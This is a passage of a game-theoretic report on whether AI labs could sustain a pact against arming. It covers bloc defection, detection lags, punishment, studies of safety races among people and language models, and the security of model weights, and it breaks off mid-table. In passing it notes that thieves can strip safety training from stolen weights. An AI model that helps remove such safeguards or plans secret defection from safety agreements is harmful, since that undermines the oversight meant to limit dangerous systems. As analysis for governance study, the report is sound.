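| Labs in the bloc | Largest head start at which they keep the pact | Chance of winning at *a* = 2.2 | Payoff for each member | Payoff for each lab outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 42% | 17.9 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 69% | 23.6 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 87% | 25.1 | 1.7 |

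A large bloc does better because the two sides spend less on arms when the fight is lopsided. Together they spend 48.8 when one lab fights three, but only 22.9 when three labs fight one, because the fourth has so little chance of winning. The fourth lab ends up 23.3 worse off than under the pact. Subtracting the 22.9 spent on arms leaves about 0.4 for the three to share.

This breach counts only if the three labs would not betray each other afterwards. After winning, they would have a prize of 100 to share, and the same rule would apply with *n* = 3. One lab would attack the other two only if its head start were above 2.73, and two would attack the third only if theirs were above 2.22. At 2.2, a lab attacking alone would get 27.4 and two attacking together would get 33.2 each, while sharing would give each lab 33.3. The three would therefore share the prize, and their breach would last. At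 that head start, the pact is a Nash equilibrium but not coalition-proof.

Each member of the bloc gains only about 0.14 by breaking the pact and would lose only about 0.14 by joining one partner against the other. The calculation shows that a pact can be safe against any lab acting alone and still fail against a group, but these margins are too small to read much into the exact number at which it fails.

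If the three instead expect to fight each other for the prize, winning would be worth only a third as much to them. They would arm less, win 69% of the time and get about 5.3 each, so no lab would give up 25 to join. Each lab gains from joining the bloc only if it is more than 99% sure that the three will share peacefully.

### Does distrust protect the pact?

A slightly larger head start may seem to rescue the pact. With a head start of 2.3, two of the three winners would gain by turning on the third, and those two would then stay together. The bloc of three would break up, so its breach would not count.

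But the labs that defend the pact would have the same problem. After three labs beat a lone defector, they would have a prize to share, and two of them would gain by turning on the third. If each thinks it equally likely to be the one left out, the prize is worth only about 71 to the three together, so they arm less to begin with. The lone defector's payoff then rises from 18.8 to 27.1, and it breaks the pact without partners.

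The same reasoning rules out every larger head start. If the first lab to strike always has the same advantage, a pact among four labs holds for head starts up to 2.15 and fails above that. Distrust among the labs makes a bloc less likely to last, but it also makes them less willing to fight for each other.

Whether a bloc holds together depends partly on where its head start comes from. A lab that gains its advantage by surprise can surprise its partners too. But if the advantage comes from a better model that the whole bloc uses, no member has much of an edge over the others. The three labs would then stay together even if they were five or ten times as effective as the lab they left out. Labs could also gain a head start by combining their research, even if none of them had a lead alone, so evidence that no single lab is far ahead would not prove that no bloc could be.

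### A limit that holds for any number of labs

No bloc gains if the head start is 2 or less. A bloc that leaves anybody out has *k* members, fewer than the *n* labs in total, so √(*n*/*k*) is above 1 and the limit is above 2. This holds for any number of remaining labs, so it also covers later betrayals. With a head start below 2, the pact is also a strong Nash equilibrium, because no group can gain even briefly.

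Adding labs makes it harder for one lab to break the agreement alone but easier for nearly all of them to break it together. With nine labs, a lone lab needs a head start above 4, while a bloc of eight needs one only slightly above 2.06. The largest bloc sets the limit for the whole pact, and that limit falls from 2.41 with two labs to 2.22 with three, 2.15 with four and 2.05 with ten.

The limit of 2 depends on the same generous assumptions as the limit for a lone lab. If the cost of arms rises with the square of the amount, the safe limit drops to 1.5. If the labs outside a bloc fight separately, even a pair can profit. With a head start of 2.2, each lab in a bloc of two gets 23.6 against a united response and 31.7 against two labs that fight separately.

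### A model in which only the loner gains

Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran (2002), in *When does universal peace prevail?*, ask almost the same question about conflict in general. In their model, identical players can share a prize peacefully or split into groups that compete for it in a Tullock contest. The winning group's members divide the prize equally without fighting again. Peace among all the players is always the most efficient arrangement because they waste nothing on fighting.

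Bloch and colleagues find that the danger comes from a member who breaks away alone. They consider both players who choose their own effort and groups that coordinate it, and they include no head start. The table shows each member's payoff when part of a group of four breaks away and the rest stay together, with the prize set at 100.

| Players who break away | Bloch and colleagues, separate effort | Bloch and colleagues, coordinated effort | Four-lab example, *a* = 1 | Four-lab example, *a* = 2.2 |
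|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 25 | 6.3 | 17.9 |
| 2 | 21.9 | 19 | 12.5 | 23.6 |
| 3 | 15.3 | 14 | 18.8 | 25.1 |

Peace gives each player 25 in every column. In their model, larger breakaway groups do worse, whereas in the four-lab example they do better.

The disagreement comes from how a group's size affects its strength. When players choose their effort separately, each member of a large group works less, because it would get only a small share of the prize and can leave the work to others. This offsets the advantage of having more members, so every group ends up with the same total effort and the same chance of winning. A player alone against a group of three wins half the time and keeps the whole prize when it wins. When members coordinate their effort, larger groups win more often, but each member still contributes only its own effort, and each extra unit of effort is harder to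 supply than the last.

In the four-lab example, arms are software. The bloc develops them once and runs them on every member's chips, so each new member multiplies the strength of everything the bloc has already built. If extra chips added nothing, a lone lab with a head start of 2.2 would get 47.3, each lab in a bloc of two would get 23.6, and each lab in a bloc of three would get 15.8. Bloch and colleagues find the same pattern. Whether loners or blocs are the greater threat to a pact therefore depends on whether chips or talent limit what a lab can do with its arms. A cyberweapon that runs on a few machines favours the loner, while weapons that need huge amounts of computing power, such as millions of AI agents working at once, favour the bloc.

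The two models also differ on how the others can best deter a lone defector. Bloch and colleagues find that a loner gains if the others stay together and loses if they all split up, because it then faces three rivals with the same chance of winning as its own, instead of one. In the four-lab example, the others deter a lone lab far better by responding together than by splitting up.

They then let the players foresee how others will respond. One player proposes a group, the invited members accept or refuse, and the remaining players then form groups of their own. Once any group has broken away, everyone after it prefers to go alone. With four players, a player who broke away alone would get 15.6, each member of a pair 13.9, and each member of a group of three 15.3. These payoffs are all lower than the 25 each player gets under universal peace, so the first player proposes a group of everybody,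 and universal peace is the only equilibrium. This proof covers only players who choose their effort separately.

Their second model is closer to a struggle for control. Players care about which policy the winner imposes, even if they lose. A player with extreme policy preferences gains by breaking away if the others choose their effort separately, but not if they coordinate. A lab whose aims differ sharply from its rivals' might likewise stay in the agreement only if it expected them to coordinate.

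### Will the winners share?

The four-lab example assumes that the winners can share the prize without fighting over it. Joan Esteban and József Sákovics (2003), in *Olson vs. Coase*, instead model three contenders, two of whom can ally against the third but must fight each other if they win. They find that no two contenders want to ally. Allies know that much of what they win will be used up in the second fight, so they put less into the first. For the same reason, each member of the bloc of three gets only 5.3 when the members expect to fight each other.

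The two results differ only because of what happens after victory. In the example, the three winners can share safely because each fears that the other two would punish a betrayal. This reasoning works in theory, but in practice the three have just broken one promise because of another they made to each other, and each has seen how the others treat a partner they no longer need. The staged version of coalition-proofness does not account for the resulting loss of trust, because it compares only future payoffs.

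*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2008) reaches a conclusion much closer to the example. In its model, people with different amounts of power compete to rule, and any group with most of the power can throw out the rest without losing anything. Nobody can make a binding promise. A ruling group lasts only if no smaller group within it could throw out the others and then stay in power.

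If power is divided almost equally, two people cannot rule together, because the slightly stronger one would remove the other. Three people can, because any two who could throw out the third know that the weaker of them would be removed next. Four cannot, because three would throw out the fourth and stay together. Under majority rule, the only groups that last have 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on members. For four labs of almost equal strength, this means three would expel the fourth, as in the example with a head start of 2.2.

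But in their model, a majority bloc needs no head start, because it always wins and loses nothing in doing so. In the example, the fourth lab can fight back, and the losses from beating it deter the other three from breaking the pact whenever the head start is 2 or less. The warning from their model therefore applies to a weapon so decisive that the side with more computing power wins without a real fight.

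*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Scott Barrett, 1994) studies countries that can agree to cut pollution. An agreement is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett finds that when cooperation would bring large benefits, only a few countries join, and that large agreements last only when they achieve little more than countries would achieve without an agreement.

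That pessimistic result does not carry over directly to a pact that would save labs most of the prize, because a lab that leaves has to fight the others. A country that leaves an environmental agreement still benefits from the remaining members' pollution cuts, and the worst they do in response is cut a little less. But Barrett's problem reappears among the labs that respond, since each would rather let the others do the fighting. His test also considers only one country leaving at a time, so an agreement that passes it could still fail if several members left together.

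### Would labs conspire?

Coalition-proofness matters only if labs can make side deals, and secret talks among fierce competitors may seem unlikely. If the fourth lab learned of the plan in time to remove the bloc's head start, each member's payoff would fall from 25.1 to 18.8. With these numbers, a 3% chance of such a leak is enough to make the bloc not worth forming.

But labs have to talk to negotiate a pact, and they could also use those talks to plan to break it together. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026 and will "meet regularly" to set safety standards. Nothing suggests that they intend to discuss weapons, but a bloc could use such regular contact to coordinate.

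Antitrust law may restrict an open pact more than a hidden bloc. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that the law might prevent labs from agreeing to pause development. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. According to the Center for AI Safety, a lawsuit already accuses four labs of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. But a bloc formed to win a military contract might not need secrecy, because companies often bid for such contracts as a team.

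A lab must also be more than 99% sure of its place in the bloc before joining is worth the risk, because members gain 0.14 each and the lab left out loses 23.3. If each of the four labs were equally likely to be left out, each would have an expected payoff of 19.3 from the breach. All four would then prefer the pact, even though any three of them could gain by breaking it. A bloc is easier to form when it is obvious which lab would be left out, for example because of a long-standing feud or because one lab is in another country.

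### Unequal labs

Real labs differ in both their strength and their share of the prize. Suppose first that the two match, so that a lab with 10% of the chips also gets 10% of the prize under the pact. A bloc with total share *s* is then deterred if its head start *a* ≤ 1 + 1/√*s*. This limit is still always above 2. The weakest lab is the least likely to defect and the most likely to have the others defect against it. For example, a lone lab with 10% of the chips would need a head start of more than 4.16 to gain by defecting, while three labs with 30% each would need only 2.05 to gain by defecting against it.

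The danger is greater when labs' shares of the prize do not match their strength. Two labs that together have half of the chips but only a fifth of the prize would gain from fighting with a head start of about 0.81, which means they would fight even if their arms were slightly worse than those of the labs that respond. A pact that keeps shares tied to an old ranking while weaker labs catch up would therefore become less stable each year.

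A leader might be able to trade discoveries for a laggard's restraint. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal is self-enforcing under some conditions. When the rewards of being first are high, however, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. Among four labs, such a deal might also give the leader's discoveries to labs that later break the agreement together.

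### Partners from outside the bloc

The labs left out may respond by forming their own bloc. The calculations already include this response whenever at least two labs are left out, which is why a bloc of two gains nothing at a head start of 2.2. A bloc of three leaves out only one lab, which has no one inside the pact to ally with. If that lab found an outside ally as strong as one lab, such as a government's own AI project, each member of the bloc would get 19.6, and the three would do better to keep the pact.

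The lab left out could also win over a member of the bloc. Bernheim and his co-authors count only further betrayals among the bloc's own members, so their definition excludes a deal with an outsider. Suppose the fourth lab offers to pay for all the arms if one of the three changes sides, and the new pair catches the other two by surprise and gains the head start of 2.2. If they share the prize equally, the lab that changes sides gets 34.4 instead of 25.1, and the fourth lab gets 12.9 instead of 1.7. Neither would then betray the other, since neither could profit from doing so with a head start below 2.41.

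Like the five coins, the prize can therefore draw labs from one bloc to another. This makes the first breach less tempting for labs that look ahead, because no member can be sure of staying on the winning side, but it does not restore the pact once a lab has broken it. Coalition-proofness may therefore understate how stable a pact is when its labs foresee such offers. It overstates that stability if a rich outside customer pays the bloc to arm. In the example, an outside payment of as little as 2 to each member would make a bloc of two profitable at a head start of 2.2.

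Contracts can also protect cooperation against groups that would defect together. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) studies contracts that make cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning that no group of players can all gain by defecting together. Labs that cannot rely on a court would need another way to make such a contract binding.

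## Can detection and later punishment hold the agreement together?

So far this report has treated the pact as a single decision, in which a lab or a bloc arms, the others respond, and one fight settles who gets the prize. In practice the labs would face the same choice every month or quarter, and a lab that cheated would have to deal with its rivals afterwards. The threat of later punishment can hold a pact together even if cheating would benefit a lab today, provided that its rivals notice in time.

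### How quickly must the others notice?

Suppose the four labs in the running example share a prize of 100 in every period instead of only once. While the pact holds, each gets *c* per period. A lab that arms in secret gets a larger amount, *d*, per period until the others discover the breach *L* periods after it began. From then on, all four arm openly and each gets a smaller amount, *p*, per period. Each lab values income in the next period at δ times the same income now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

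Keeping the pact for good is worth *c*/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth *d*(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) before discovery and *p*δ^L/(1 − δ) afterwards. A lab therefore keeps the pact if

δ^L ≥ (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *p*).

The left side is the weight a lab gives today to the period when punishment starts. The right side is small if the lab gains little from cheating or if open arming would hurt it badly.

Under the pact, *c* is 25. If all four arm openly, each keeps 6.25, as in the one-shot contest without a pact. Let *d* be 40, assuming that a lab with hidden arms can win more than its share but not everything. The right side is then 15/33.75, or about 0.44. If δ is 0.9, then δ^7 is 0.48 and δ^8 is 0.43, so the pact holds if the others notice within 7 periods. If secret arms won the whole prize of 100, the others would have to notice within 2 periods.

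Inspectors may also find a breach at a random time instead of after a fixed delay. In the example, an 8.9% chance of discovery in each period is enough to deter cheating, an average wait of about 11 periods. Random discovery can be slower on average than a fixed delay and still deter cheating, because an early discovery hurts the cheating lab much more than a late one helps it.

False alarms can also weaken the pact. Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a breach in each period, and the labs then arm permanently. The pact is now worth the equivalent of only 19.2 per period to each lab, and the other labs must notice a real breach within 5 periods instead of 7.

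### Would the others carry out the threat?

Punishing a breach by arming openly hurts the labs that punish as much as the lab that cheated. After a breach, all four would rather go back to 25 each than stay at 6.25, and the lab that cheated can propose that return. If the labs expect to forgive one another, the threat deters no one. Requiring the agreement to be coalition-proof raises the same problem, because all four labs can gain by abandoning the punishment together.

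A shorter punishment is easier to believe, and it can be enough if the other labs detect a breach quickly. If they notice after one period, one period of open arming deters the breach. Deterrence takes four periods of open arming if they notice after three, eight if they notice after five, and twenty if they notice after seven.

The others could also punish the cheat without fighting. They could offer to disarm only if the cheat accepts 6.25 per period from then on, which would leave 31.25 for each of them. The cheat would do no worse than if it kept fighting, and the other three would do better than before the breach, so they would have little reason to forgive. But the three would have to stay united, since the cheat could offer one of them a better deal to change sides.

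Later punishment works less well against a bloc. Suppose three labs secretly arm together and take the fourth lab's share, so that each gets 33.3 per period. Only the fourth lab is left to detect the breach. If it does and the three fight it together without a head start, each of them nets 18.8 per period, so deterring them requires detection within 5 periods. If the three have a head start of 2.2, each nets 25.1 after detection, slightly more than it gets under the pact, so even immediate detection would not deter them.

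### Why an approaching finish weakens the threat

Punishment also needs enough time to work. Suppose the contest has a 20% chance of ending for good in each period, perhaps because somebody builds an AI system so powerful that no rival can respond. A future period counts only if the contest lasts that long, so the weight of each period relative to the one before it falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Since 0.72² is 0.52 and 0.72³ is 0.37, the other labs must notice a breach within 2 periods.

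Patience hardly helps when the contest could end in any period. If the contest never ended, a patient lab with a discount factor (δ) of 0.99 would keep the agreement even if detection took 80 periods. With a 20% chance of the contest ending in each period, the same lab would keep the agreement only if defection were detected within 3 periods.

The limit of 2 periods applies if labs earn nothing after the contest ends, or if each lab keeps earning what it earned when the contest ended. But the ending might reward or expose a secret breach, which would change the answer completely. In the table, labs that kept the pact continue to get 25 per period.

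| What a lab with a still-secret breach gets per period once the contest has ended | How quickly the others must notice to deter it |
|---|---|
| 40, as before | Within 2 periods |
| 100, because it takes the whole prize | Even 1 period is too slow |
| 6.25, because the breach comes to light and the others punish it | Any delay will do |

If the winner takes everything, the threat of punishment can protect the agreement only when the chance of the race ending is below about 18% per period, even if cheating is detected after one period. But if labs can still lose their share after the race for earlier cheating, a 20% chance of the race ending in each period helps the agreement, because cheats are caught when it ends. This penalty would require someone with the power to take that share from a lab that may by then have the strongest AI.

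Whether a lab keeps the pact depends on how soon it expects decisive AI to arrive, even if it is wrong. With a detection lag of 2 periods, the pact survives if the labs put the chance of arrival at no more than about 26% per period, so a lab that estimates 5% would keep the pact and one that estimates 30% would break it. The lab that expects decisive AI soonest is therefore the most likely to cheat, whether or not it is the closest to building it.

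The pact may even fail well before the end is near. If all the labs know that the chance of an ending will be too high for the pact to hold by next year, they expect everybody to arm then, whatever anybody does now. The threat to arm next year therefore cannot deter a breach this year, so the labs have no reason to wait. This unravelling occurs if the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each lab prefers to keep the pact as long as the others do, so the pact can last until the final period.

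### What states can prove to each other

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (Sytsma and Moon, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about timing and adds a reason why detection might fail. It models restraint as a game between rival states that cannot directly observe each other's compliance. Each state first chooses how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, beyond what its domestic policy already requires. The states then interact repeatedly until AGI arrives, and in every period each one complies, races openly or cheats in secret.

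The stages are connected because a government that cannot see what its own AI companies are doing cannot show a rival that they are holding back. RAND finds that whether restraint is feasible depends on whichever rival has more to lose from transparency. Even when both states prefer restraint, it can fail because one doubts that the other will ever make its actions verifiable.

RAND finds that fear of catastrophe deters some cheating. Even if nobody is watching, a state has a reason not to breach an agreement if it expects the resulting disaster to harm it too. In the four-lab example, if the added risk reduced the cheating lab's payoff by 15 per period, *d* would fall from 40 to 25, and the lab would gain nothing from cheating even if its rivals never found out. But only detection can deter a state that cheats purely to reach AGI first.

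As AGI seems to come closer, less time remains to punish a cheat, so verification becomes a weaker deterrent. RAND concludes that only measures that link a state's position after AGI to its conduct beforehand might still deter cheating at that stage. It advises states to develop these measures early, while ordinary punishment can still back them up. The last row of the table above gives a simple example.

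This model describes states, and some of its results apply to labs better than others. The distinction between two kinds of cheating does apply, and it makes the pact harder to sustain. A lab that arms seeks an advantage and has little shared danger to fear, so its rivals have to rely on detection. The point about oversight also applies, because a lab that does not know how its own teams use its models cannot prove that it has complied.

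However, a lab has less control over its own transparency than a government does. RAND recommends registries of computing power, licences and audits of facilities, which a government can impose on its companies. A lab can open its own records, but it cannot order a rival to do the same, and its government may forbid it to reveal military work. Which checks could work without exposing secrets is a question for the terms of an agreement.

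### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms and derive how long a breach can stay hidden before restraint fails. Each firm's speed ranges from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The firms can avoid all risk of the shared disaster by "pacing", or advancing at exactly *g*.

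A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability improves and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's improves. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits therefore grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). The "effective hazard" is the constant disaster rate that would make endless racing as valuable as it is in the model. If it is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is worth more to both firms than pacing, so pacing cannot last.

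Racing stops being an equilibrium only above a higher level of risk, (1 − *g*)α, because a firm that slows down while its rival always races gives up its own growth without slowing the rival. If safety advances at half the maximum speed, with α = 2 and β = 1, the two levels are 0.5 and 1, and both racing and pacing are equilibria between them.

One of the paper's simulations uses these values with an effective hazard of 0.9. Pacing is an equilibrium in that simulation, but a leader cannot bring it about alone. If its rival always races, the leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit flow by racing from the start, but only 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up and then resuming racing.

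When racing is also an equilibrium, both firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either departs from the plan. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat works whenever each firm values permanent pacing at least as much as mutual racing. Faster progress in safety, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But pacing may be impossible to sustain if the firms are already too far ahead of safety. A leader would then prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would leave it exposed to the risk for too long.

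They then let each firm hide its progress. A new model stays internal for a time *L* and becomes visible only when the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly races during this time builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, and its rival cannot undo that lead by racing afterwards. The result depends on the level of risk:

- At low risk, pacing fails however short the lag is.
- At middling risk, pacing can last if the lag is below a certain limit.
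- At high risk, pacing can last whatever the lag is, because a firm does not want to get ahead of safety even if nobody would respond.

If the disaster rate is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the condition at middling risk has the same form as the one for the four labs: e^(−κL) ≥ (*D* − *P*)/(*D* − *R*). Here, *D* is the value of racing against a rival that never finds out, *P* is the value of pacing, *R* is the value of mutual racing, and κ is the rate at which future payoffs lose weight.

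With the example values and the paper's discount rate of 3, lowering the disaster rate from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts the longest allowable lag from 0.61 to 0.09. A moderate fall in the shared danger can therefore make quick detection far more urgent. These limits do not translate directly into months, because one unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.

A lasting lead has the same effect when labs arm. The four-lab example assumed that open arming would return every lab to 6.25, with the cheat keeping no advantage from its secret work. Suppose instead that each secret period adds 0.3 to the cheat's head start, and that the other three labs respond together. After four secret periods, the head start is 2.2 and the cheat nets 17.9 per period even after discovery. For the agreement to hold, the others must notice the cheating within 3 periods, compared with 7 if the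 lead did not last.

Arms restraint depends less on shared danger than pacing does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In that model, two firms that race without any danger both earn more than if they held back, so they have no reason to pace themselves. Labs that arm against each other waste most of the prize even if no accident ever happens. Mutual arming is therefore a punishment even without shared danger, although the labs lose the added protection that fear of disaster would give.

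Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator who tracks a firm's internal research could shorten the lag. But their results also show that mutual racing remains a Nash equilibrium whatever the lag, so quick detection makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Repeated interaction doesn't guarantee restraint either, since it intensified competition in Root's model.

### Who stops first?

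To start a pact, labs that are already racing must see one another stop. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men in *Racing to Ruin*, which studies how the speed of news affects two firms that can each stop permanently.

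If news is instant, the race never passes a certain limit. The paper also covers the case where news arrives after a random delay. Until it arrives, a firm that has stopped falls behind while its rival carries on, and the risk of disaster remains. If news travels too slowly, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. If it travels quickly enough, they always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second. Under some further conditions, they overshoot the limit by an average distance that is at most proportional to the average delay.

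Trust matters as well as speed. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that would each stop at once if they knew the other would, but each suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If trust is moderate, the firms may either stop immediately or race forever. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

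Better monitoring can do harm when trust is moderate. When a firm can find out sooner whether its rival has stopped, it loses less by waiting to see before stopping itself, but if both firms wait, neither stops. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early, while a larger improvement restores it, because a firm that stops can then count on its rival to respond quickly.

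This is a reason for the labs to set a common start date. If all four agree to stop military work on the same day, none of them has to go first. They would still be tempted to wait, since a lab could miss the date by a month and claim that it was checking on the others.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

An older, widely cited model of teams giving up safety for speed seems to contradict the case for openness. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, find that the danger can grow with the number of teams and the enmity between them. To their surprise, they also find that it increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own.

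Knowing where rivals stand can lead a team to take more risk. Suppose the team with the highest combination of skill and risk-taking wins. If a team knows nothing about its rivals, neglecting safety a little more only slightly improves its chance of winning. But if it knows a rival is level with it, it can turn a tie into a certain win by taking slightly more risk than the rival. The rival knows this too, so each has a reason to take still more risk. A team that learns it is far ahead can be careful and still win, so the overall effect depends on how often races are close.

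The two results differ mainly because Armstrong and colleagues model a single decision. Fudenberg and Koh point out that questions of observation and later coordination do not arise in such a model. No team can respond to what another does, and information can affect only that one choice. In a repeated game, the same information also lets teams hold back on the condition that others do.

The kind of information matters too. Armstrong and colleagues ask what happens when teams know how capable their rivals are, but enforcing a pact requires knowing whether a lab has kept its promise. Ideally, inspectors would report whether a lab had trained a model for attacks or sold access to a weapons maker, without revealing how capable its models are. This is hard in practice, because an inspector who checks whether a model can break into computer networks will also learn how well it does so, and a rival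 who hears the answer may decide that it has to catch up. Espionage would also give labs information about each other, but with none of these limits on what they learn.

Both effects can operate in the same pact. If the labs knew that all four were level, a small secret advantage would be more valuable, which raises *d*. Quicker discovery would reduce *L*. In the four-lab example, if *d* rises from 40 to 60 because the race is known to be close, the others have to notice a defection within 4 periods instead of 7. Openness about capabilities therefore helps the pact only if it speeds up detection enough to offset the greater temptation.

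### How people behave in a race

All of these models assume that players calculate well and expect others to do so. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people online and matched them in pairs, with each person playing a company. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development at the same time, then saw what the other had chosen.

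Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe development also paid more in the round itself:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from playing safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Payoff from playing unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company that was ahead at the end won 100, or the two split it if they were level. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. This risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which it had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

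Of the 471 recruits, 340 finished the experiment, and the main analysis uses 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The data did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People facing a maximum risk of 90% played unsafe about as often as people facing 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. People facing a maximum risk of 10%, a group the researchers added later, seem to have played unsafe more often than the rest. One figure caption in the paper states the opposite, but the signs of the test statistics and the regressions both support this reading.

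The more interesting findings come from unplanned analyses. In the strongest of these findings, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. This fits the idea that a breach provokes a response, which a threat of punishment requires. But it is unclear how much of the effect is a response, because some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. In an analysis that allows for such differences between pairs, the effect is smaller and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

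The result in the paper's title is also less solid than it sounds. If both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each further step that a player was behind raised the odds of unsafe play by about a third. This effect is statistically significant only when the analysis controls for the player's first-round choice. After a player had chosen unsafe development, being further ahead instead went with slightly more unsafe play. So the evidence that falling behind makes people take risks comes mainly from pairs that were both holding back. Labs keeping a pact are also holding back, though, and one that has kept its promise and sees a rival pull ahead might be the most likely to break it.

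Fernández Domingos and Han also compare the results with a model of four simple strategies: always play safe, always play unsafe, start safe and then copy the rival, and start unsafe and then copy the rival. When successful strategies spread strongly in the model, always playing unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%, starting unsafe and then copying does best at 60%, and starting safe and then copying does best at 90%. The model matched people's behaviour best when success had very little effect on which strategies spread and there was a lot of random choice, so people were evidently much less consistent than the four strategies.

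The experiment has more basic limitations as a test of an arms pact. Two players who both play unsafe get 2 each per round, while two who both play safe get only 1. Mutual unsafe play is therefore a weak punishment, whereas mutual arming in the four-lab example costs each lab three quarters of its income. The danger also falls only on the player who takes the risk. And each player sees the rival's choice after a single round, so nobody can cheat in secret.

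Labs also differ from these players because boards, investors, staff and governments influence what a lab does, and its leaders know their rivals personally and have reputations to protect. The players were individuals paired with strangers for about nine rounds, and over half came from South Africa or Poland. The experiment can show that people react to what a rival does even when their own attitude to risk does not explain their choices, but not how often real labs would cheat or how quickly they would retaliate.

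### How language models behave in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the race with language models instead of people and extended it to groups of up to five. They tested seven models, and before interpreting the choices, they checked whether the models understood the game.

Models answered many of those checks poorly. They could recall the rules well and still lose track of the state of the race or miscalculate what a choice was worth. When the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic or changed the answer format, a model's later choices could change under the same rules. An unsafe move may therefore come from a mistake or the wording of the prompt rather than from strategy.

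The models also played differently from one another. Some chose unsafe development at similar rates but responded quite differently to risk, to the rival's last move and to being behind. In races with three to five players, unsafe play did not steadily rise or fall as the group grew. The effect of a player's rank depended on the model and the personality its prompt assigned. Pham and colleagues describe these results as exploratory and limited to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

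A steady effect of group size would also have been hard to interpret, because adding a player both increases the number of rivals and makes restraint less profitable. Under the paper's payoff formula, if everybody plays safe, each player earns 1 per round in a group of two, 0.33 in a group of three and nothing in a group of four, and loses 0.2 in a group of five. If everybody plays unsafe, each earns 2, 1.33, 1 and 0.8 respectively.

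Language models can play thousands of such races cheaply, which makes them useful for finding flaws in an experiment before people take part. Their choices are weak evidence of how companies would behave, and the study does not present them as a substitute even for human participants. A closer test of the pact would let four players promise restraint, conceal a breach for several rounds and make side deals, none of which either experiment includes.

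## How secure are the labs' model weights?

The calculations so far assume that each lab controls the models it builds. But weights can be stolen, so the pact also depends on how well each lab guards them.

### What a thief gains and still lacks

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost and the work of collecting data and improving algorithms. To run the model, the thief needs only chips and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because it is a small amount of information that many employees need. A thief may also be able to infer it from the weights.

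A lab cannot monitor a stolen copy of its model or switch it off. Thieves can also remove the safety training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, as Thiergart points out in *Security* (2025), a talk on protecting data centres and weights.

Thieves can use a stolen model only as much as their chips allow. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At that price, a million words cost less than $7, which any criminal can afford. But running a million copies that each produced a million words a day could cost nearly $7 million a day and would need a large data centre. In the four-lab example, a weapon's strength is proportional to the number of chips it runs on, so a thief with a tenth of a lab's chips would get a tenth of the strength from the same weapon.

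Thieves may also be unable to build the next version. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that the know-how behind a model is scattered across code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, so nobody can steal it all in a single file. A stolen model therefore falls behind as the lab improves its own. But know-how can leak too, sometimes through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and Thiergart considers it even harder to guard than weights.

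A sufficiently capable stolen model might do some of the work of the engineers a thief lacks. AI Lab Watch, a site that assesses labs' safety plans, considers a future model that helps a lab as much as if its employees worked ten times faster. Its author estimates that the lab would progress only three times as fast overall, because chips matter more than labour. A rival lab or a state with its own data centres could use such a model to catch up, but a criminal group with few chips would gain much less.

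### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced a scale of five security levels, which labs and their critics now use. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
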